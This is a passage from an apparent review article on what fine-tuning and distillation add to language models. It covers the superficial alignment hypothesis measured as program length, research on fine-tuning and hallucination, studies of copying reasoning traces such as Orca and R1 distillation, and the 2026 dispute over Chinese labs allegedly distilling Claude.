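Fine-tuning can therefore add usable facts, though a hundred of them hardly contradict the claim that "almost" all knowledge comes from pretraining. It was also a poor way to add them compared with putting the event in the prompt, which brought the practised copy to 71%. After fine-tuning, false recollections of the events remained a major source of error.

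### Measuring superficiality in bits

Part of this dispute is about words, because LIMA's definition doesn't settle what counts as a capability or a format. Supporters can point to how little data it takes to get a good score, and critics to how much the score improves with more. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the disputed words with a length. Their running example is school mathematics: the input might ask how many fruits three apples and two oranges make, and the answer "five" scores 1. The complexity of a task T at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches that score:

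C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The complexity given a model is the same thing for programs that can use the model's weights θ:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch has to understand English, plan the steps and calculate, so it is presumably very long. If the program can use a good pre-trained model, it only has to supply what the model lacks. The hypothesis is then that many complex tasks need only a short program once a pre-trained model is available.

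Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs containing a compressed prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a small add-on to the weights. Without these programs, none of their pre-trained models scored above 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the open model OLMo3 32B to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%.

Including the target score in the definition answers the critics' main objection. Raghavendra and colleagues had taken the hypothesis to mean that a model should stop improving at a task after a few examples. Under this definition, reaching 78.4% can take 151 kilobytes and the next few points far more, without contradiction. The 545-byte result, though it comes from a different and larger model, also makes it plausible that much of the jump from 14.7% to 46.5% was ability that Llama-3 already had.

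The new definition also has gaps. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled cut-off for a short program or a high score, so they don't set one. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so every length is an upper bound. They couldn't measure how complex school mathematics is without a model, so how much a model contributes is still unknown. The lengths also don't count the search that produced each program, which may have used a whole training set.

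More importantly, the hypothesis is no longer about format. A 151-kilobyte file has room for thousands of facts, so a short program could change more than a model's style. Short programs also did not recover everything that ordinary post-training provides. The team's best GSM8K score with the pre-trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model, was 58.4%, using a program of about 6 gigabytes. The model reached 82.8% after its developers' post-training, which included GSM8K's training problems.

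### Does training on unknown facts teach a model to guess?

The Berkeley preprint also warns that developers may want to avoid imitating better models, because training a student model on facts it hasn't learned teaches it "to guess or hallucinate". The team credited this idea to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and to the researchers Leo Gao and Yoav Goldberg. In fine-tuning, when the teacher's answer contains a fact the student hasn't learned, the student can still reduce its penalty by making confident statements of that kind more probable, while admitting ignorance would raise the penalty.

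Two of the Berkeley authors, Eric Wallace and Sergey Levine, later helped test this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang et al., 2024). The researchers measured how unfamiliar each trivia question was to Llama 2 7B and then varied the training answers. When they trained the model on the correct answer to every question, it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When they replaced the training answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that response instead. Assigning the same number of "I don't know" answers without regard to familiarity did not have this effect. A model evidently learns how to respond to unfamiliar questions from the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data.

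Unknown facts can also damage what a model did know. Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of unknown facts in the training set and found that test accuracy closely followed a line:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a fraction of the training set. PaLM 2-S learned the unknown facts much more slowly, so they did almost no harm if training stopped after five to ten passes, when accuracy peaked. After 50 passes over unknown facts alone, accuracy on the facts it had known best was 55.8%, down from 95.6% at the earlier stopping point. The Berkeley students made a single pass, so this probably affected them little.

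*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the natural explanation for the damage, that the model picks up a habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues reproduced a loss of about 15 points on known facts with newer models, then taught a model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others had random codes. If the model were merely learning to guess, both kinds of name should do equal harm. After a million invented facts, training on realistic names had lowered its score on real places by 39 points, and training on codes had lowered it by no more than 4. New facts apparently interfere with stored facts about similar things. This is compatible with the results of Kang and colleagues, who studied questions the model had never been able to answer, while Kaplan and colleagues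 studied questions it used to get right.

They also measured the damage from a real imitation dataset by fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 on 15,000 of Alpaca's examples. Its accuracy on a set of known facts fell 2.6 points, even though a model judge preferred its answers more often than before. When they added a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier probabilities, accuracy rose 3.1 points instead.

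In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) had another model rewrite 3,468 volunteer-written answers to remove the claims that Qwen 3 4B couldn't recall. When asked for 500 short biographies, the model trained on the original answers declined 4 requests, and Wikipedia supported 36.0% of its claims. Training on the rewritten answers raised the supported share to 56.2%, but the model declined 252 requests and made only half as many supported claims in total.

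In a follow-up experiment, they trained every version on the same number of refusals and varied only the share of known claims in the other answers. The model declined 214 biographies when all the claims were known, 13 when half were, and 4 when none were. This is close to what we would expect from Schulman's argument, since a model can only learn to refuse when it doesn't know if it isn't also trained on confident answers to questions it can't answer. The share of supported claims was 51.8% with all claims known, 39.5% with half known, and 39.1% with none. A developer copying a stronger teacher would therefore probably have to remove most of what the student doesn't know from the training data to reduce guessing.

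## Copying reasoning traces: from Orca to the 2026 distillation dispute

If a teacher model writes out how it reached an answer, the student can train on those steps as well as on the teacher's facts and tone. In June 2023, less than two weeks after the Berkeley preprint, Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft used this idea in *Orca* to argue that imitation could work after all. They quoted the preprint's verdict that "model imitation is a false promise". The Berkeley team had reasoned that broadly matching ChatGPT would take an enormous dataset, far more varied than any then available. The Microsoft group argued that such a dataset was attainable and built one.

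### Orca's five million explanations

The questions came from FLAN-v2, a public collection covering some 1,900 language tasks. Mukherjee and colleagues sampled 5 million of them and added instructions, such as to think step by step and justify each step, or to answer as if explaining to a five-year-old. ChatGPT answered all 5 million, and GPT-4 also answered 1 million of them. One question was which statement is illogical, that people in the desert look forward to a flood or that they look forward to rain. The human-written answer in FLAN-v2 is one sentence about floods causing damage, while GPT-4 went through both options before choosing.

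The group then fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, also Vicuna's base model, first on ChatGPT's answers and later on GPT-4's longer ones. This took 4,000 GPU-hours, about twenty times as many as Vicuna needed but only 3% of what Meta had used to pre-train LLaMA-13B.

Mukherjee and colleagues also gave Vicuna the kind of test missing from its announcement. When GPT-4 graded its answers, Vicuna still reached 92% of ChatGPT's quality. On AGIEval, a set of multiple-choice questions from exams such as the SAT and the LSAT, it reached 62% of ChatGPT's score (their introduction gives 64%). On BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks on which earlier models had fallen short of the average human rater, it reached 48% of ChatGPT's score.

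| Test | Vicuna-13B | Orca-13B | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval (% correct) | 29.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 | 62.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (% correct) | 23.3 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 67.4 |

These scores support the Berkeley finding that a judge had graded Vicuna too generously, but they probably exaggerate how badly it reasoned. The scoring program read only the first capital letter of each response, so a model that wrote "The answer is B" got no credit because the program read a T. Vicuna often ignored the format the test asked for, and it scored 1.2% on logic puzzles about the order of seven objects. Guessing at random among the seven options would have scored 14%, so most of that failure must have come from the way Vicuna wrote its answers. Orca had an advantage here because it had trained on multiple-choice questions.

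Orca's tie with ChatGPT on BIG-Bench Hard also depends on a single task, working out when someone could have visited a place, where Orca scored 72.0% and ChatGPT 35.6%. Without that task, ChatGPT leads 49.5% to 48.7%. Orca did clearly worse on tasks that needed knowledge of sports or celebrities, and on SAT mathematics it scored 32.3% against ChatGPT's 42.7%.

Mukherjee and colleagues didn't report LLaMA-13B's scores on these two tests, so it is unknown how much Orca gained from imitation. They also didn't train a version on the same questions without the explanations, so the improvement over Vicuna could have come from the explanations, the wider range of tasks, or having about 70 times as many examples.

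The two groups disagreed less than the quotation suggests, since Mukherjee and colleagues granted that the quality of the base model was a key factor. Orca's 1,900 tasks also make it look more like local imitation repeated many times than like training on whatever conversations people had posted. Local imitation was the kind that had worked in the Berkeley experiments.

### What the working adds to the answer

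A cleaner test trains two students on the same questions, one with the teacher's working and one with only the final answers. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Distillation Game* with Llama-3.2-3B, a small base model from Meta. The teachers were the commercial models GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. They tested the students on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set from competitions.

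The untuned model's scores were so low that they need a second source. The second row of the table shows Llama-3.2-3B's scores with a few sample problems in the prompt and no extra training, as listed in Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 3B Base*, the documentation for a rival small model.

| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Untuned, with sample problems in the prompt | 25.92 | 7.44 |
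| Fine-tuned on answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Fine-tuned on Gemini's traces | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Fine-tuned on Claude's traces | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT's traces | 54.78 | 14.83 |

Training on reasoning traces raised the GSM8K score by 51 to 54 points, but the model could gain about 25 of those points without any training. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from ability the model already had but didn't show when asked directly. The comparison is rough because the two groups may have run the test differently.

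Training the answer-only student showed it what a final answer looks like, but its score rose by less than three points. A language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so a problem with several steps is hard to solve in the first few tokens of a response. Writing the steps down gives the model intermediate results to work from. The main thing the untuned model lacked was the habit of working a problem out before answering. Even allowing for that, training on the traces left it 26 to 29 points above what sample problems achieved, a gap that is hard to attribute to format.

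On MATH, training on the traces added only 1 to 5 points over training on the answers alone. The model's size doesn't explain the small gain, because in an experiment described below, a version of the same model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions rose from 36% to 68% on 500 of these problems after training on traces. The base model and the details of the training evidently matter a great deal, and results from two benchmarks aren't enough to show how much traces help in general.

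### Is copied reasoning a matter of style?

The longest traces come from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In its traces, R1 goes back over work it has already done. One problem describes a juggler with 16 balls, half of which are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. R1 correctly finds that there are four blue golf balls, then writes "Wait" and repeats the same calculations.

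A student model can easily pick up the word "Wait", but it is less clear that it learns when to stop and check. Lippmann and Yang (2025) investigated this in *Style over Substance* by producing the style artificially. They found four kinds of turning point in 17,000 successful traces from a reasoning model: noticing a mistake, checking a result, trying another approach and tying ideas together. They then told GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, to solve problems in that style, using phrases such as "Let me double-check". This gave them 18,000 synthetic traces to compare with 18,000 from R1.

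The students were all instruction-tuned before the experiment began. The table shows their scores on MATH500, a selection of 500 MATH problems.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 |
| Answers only | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 |
| Synthetic traces with wrong final answers | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 |
| Synthetic traces | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
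| R1's traces | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 |

The synthetic traces produced 87% of the gain that R1's traces did in the smallest model and 95% in the middle one, but only 54% in the largest. So the finding that synthetic traces work about as well as R1's holds best for the smaller models.

Surprisingly, Llama learned more from traces that ended in a mistake than from correct answers with no working. But Lippmann and Yang point out that the reasoning before the mistake was still correct, and they explicitly don't claim that style alone improves reasoning. On a set of graduate-level science questions, training on these traces beat training on bare answers by at most 1.5 points.

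Their experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the turning points from that of the correct solutions. GPT-4o's synthetic traces contained both, and Lippmann and Yang didn't train a student on solutions GPT-4o wrote in its ordinary manner. Training on any worked solutions might have produced much of the improvement.

The style of a reasoning trace can affect whether the answer is correct, because it includes habits such as checking a result, which can catch an error. In the Berkeley experiment, ChatGPT's imitators could add a closing summary without making an answer any more or less correct. GPT-4o's own score on MATH500 rose from 75.4% to 81.2% when it followed the instructions for writing synthetic traces. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that another student used logical connectors and human-sounding expressions about as often as R1 did, and suggested that R1's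 manner of reasoning was itself more effective.

Another of Lippmann and Yang's results shows that a student doesn't have to get its skill from the teacher. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, GPT-4o solved 5 when given the synthetic-trace instructions. Qwen2.5 32B also solved 5 before training, and 14 after training on GPT-4o's traces. The sample is small, but Qwen can't have copied an ability that GPT-4o lacked. The training more likely helped Qwen make better use of what it had already learned, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict.

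### Longer thinking in the wrong places

A student model can also copy how much its teacher writes without learning when to write more. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used arithmetic, logic and common-sense problems to compare R1 with six students that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. *Hán Dān Xué Bù* refers to a man who copied how people walked in the city of Handan and forgot his own walk.

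The students averaged 90.0% correct, against 85.7% for six comparison models and 97.2% for R1, closing 37% of the gap between the comparison models and R1. The comparison models were instruction-tuned versions from the same families, so this isn't strictly a before-and-after measurement. Most of the improvement came on syllogisms, where accuracy rose from 83.9% to 96.4%, and on problems about relations between things. Accuracy on common-sense judgements rose by only about two points.

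To measure effort, Hu and colleagues correlated the length of each trace with the time people took on the same problem. The correlation is high if a model writes more on problems that people find harder. It was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the comparison models and 0.34 for the students. The students' traces were about as long as R1's on average, but their length varied differently from problem to problem. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning gives every token of the trace equal weight, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a long trace only if it leads to a correct answer.

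They call the outcome mimicry, which is a fair word for the students' effort but not for their accuracy, since that improved. Human timing isn't necessarily the right standard for a machine, so a student that double-checks easy sums is wasteful but not wrong. They also claim that students lengthen their reasoning by a constant factor of about 2.44, however hard the problem is. This goes beyond the evidence, because the factor comes from each model's average length and accuracy, which can't show whether reasoning length changed differently on easy and hard problems.

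Accuracy doesn't always go up either. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, noticed that earlier comparisons of teachers had left out the student's score before training. They added it for six instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights, on five mathematics benchmarks, and found that in most cases training on a teacher's traces made the student worse. Some teachers were smaller than their students, which makes a loss less surprising, but students with a 72-billion-weight teacher often scored lower too.

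Kajitsuka and colleagues then picked 15 BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which the teachers led the students by more than 30 points on average. Training consistently helped on 10 or 11 of these, depending on the pair of teachers. Because they chose tasks with room to improve, this doesn't show how often distillation helps in general. The results do fit the explanation that a modern student has usually had a lot of mathematics training already, and that a teacher's traces help mainly where the student is still weak. The loss in mathematics isn't inevitable, though, because Lippmann and Yang got gains with students from the same Qwen2.5 series when R1 was the teacher.

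An unfamiliar style may cause some of the damage. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* reports that Qwen models stopped laying out their mathematics in their usual way after training on a Llama model's outputs, and argues that they reason poorly in an unfamiliar style. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* found that small models could learn less from a stronger model's polished solutions than from their own, even when the polished ones had better logic. If this is right, a developer can't choose training data by quality alone, and the strongest available teacher may be a poor choice.

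### The 2026 dispute over distillation

In 2023 the argument was about academic models that cost a few hundred dollars. By 2026 it was about some of the best open models in the world, most of them Chinese. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese labs had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from Claude, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on access from China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes them as follows:

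- MiniMax, more than 13 million, aimed at coding and the use of software tools.
- Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, more than 3.4 million, aimed at tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision.
- DeepSeek, more than 150,000, aimed at reasoning and at having Claude grade answers.

OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on China, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. None of the three labs Anthropic named had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

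Anthropic wrote that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Its announcement gives evidence about who sent the requests and what they asked for, but not about how much any model improved. Anthropic has an interest in the claim because it competes with these labs, and it used the case to argue for US export controls on advanced chips, which it had long supported. The Chinese labs have an interest in rejecting the claim, since their reputation depends on having done the engineering themselves.

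Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, estimated the effect in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay for his newsletter Interconnects. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. For the other two labs, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data had 20 billion, so he thought the labs' exchanges could meaningfully improve a model after pre-training. He still wouldn't call distillation "a crucial factor" in the labs' abilities.

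By Lambert's estimate, the two labs collected at least a thousand times as much text as the Berkeley team's largest imitation dataset. The "unwieldy amount of imitation data" that the team thought necessary may now exist. It is still small compared with pre-training data. The estimated 400 billion tokens are less than 4% of the 11.2 trillion used to train SmolLM3, which has only 3 billion weights. Token counts are a crude guide, though, since a model can learn more from a good worked solution than from a web page of the same length. Lambert also had to assume the length of an exchange, because Anthropic didn't publish it.

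Lambert's main argument is that a lab copying Claude still has to do most of the computation for reinforcement learning itself, because the student model must generate its own attempts and another model's outputs can't replace them. Anthropic did report requests for Claude to grade answers, which could be used in reinforcement learning, but Lambert thought the numbers were too small to have had a substantial effect.

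In a later essay, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models*, he wrote that distillation helps mainly in the first round of fine-tuning, which typically uses about a million prompts. He said it helps most when a lab enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics. Labs then do more data filtering and extensive reinforcement learning, and he expects copying to matter less as they spend more on these steps. He also reported that builders of open models had struggled to use the strongest models as teachers and often did better with a smaller one, which agrees with the experiments on unfamiliar styles.

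Lambert also has a stake in the dispute, because Olmo relies on text from other models and he wants open developers to be free to use it. But his account fits the experiments better than Anthropic's. Traces can quickly raise a student model's scores on a narrow set of skills, and the requests Anthropic describes were similarly narrow. Neither party compares a model trained on Claude's outputs with the same model trained without them, so the size of the gain is unknown.
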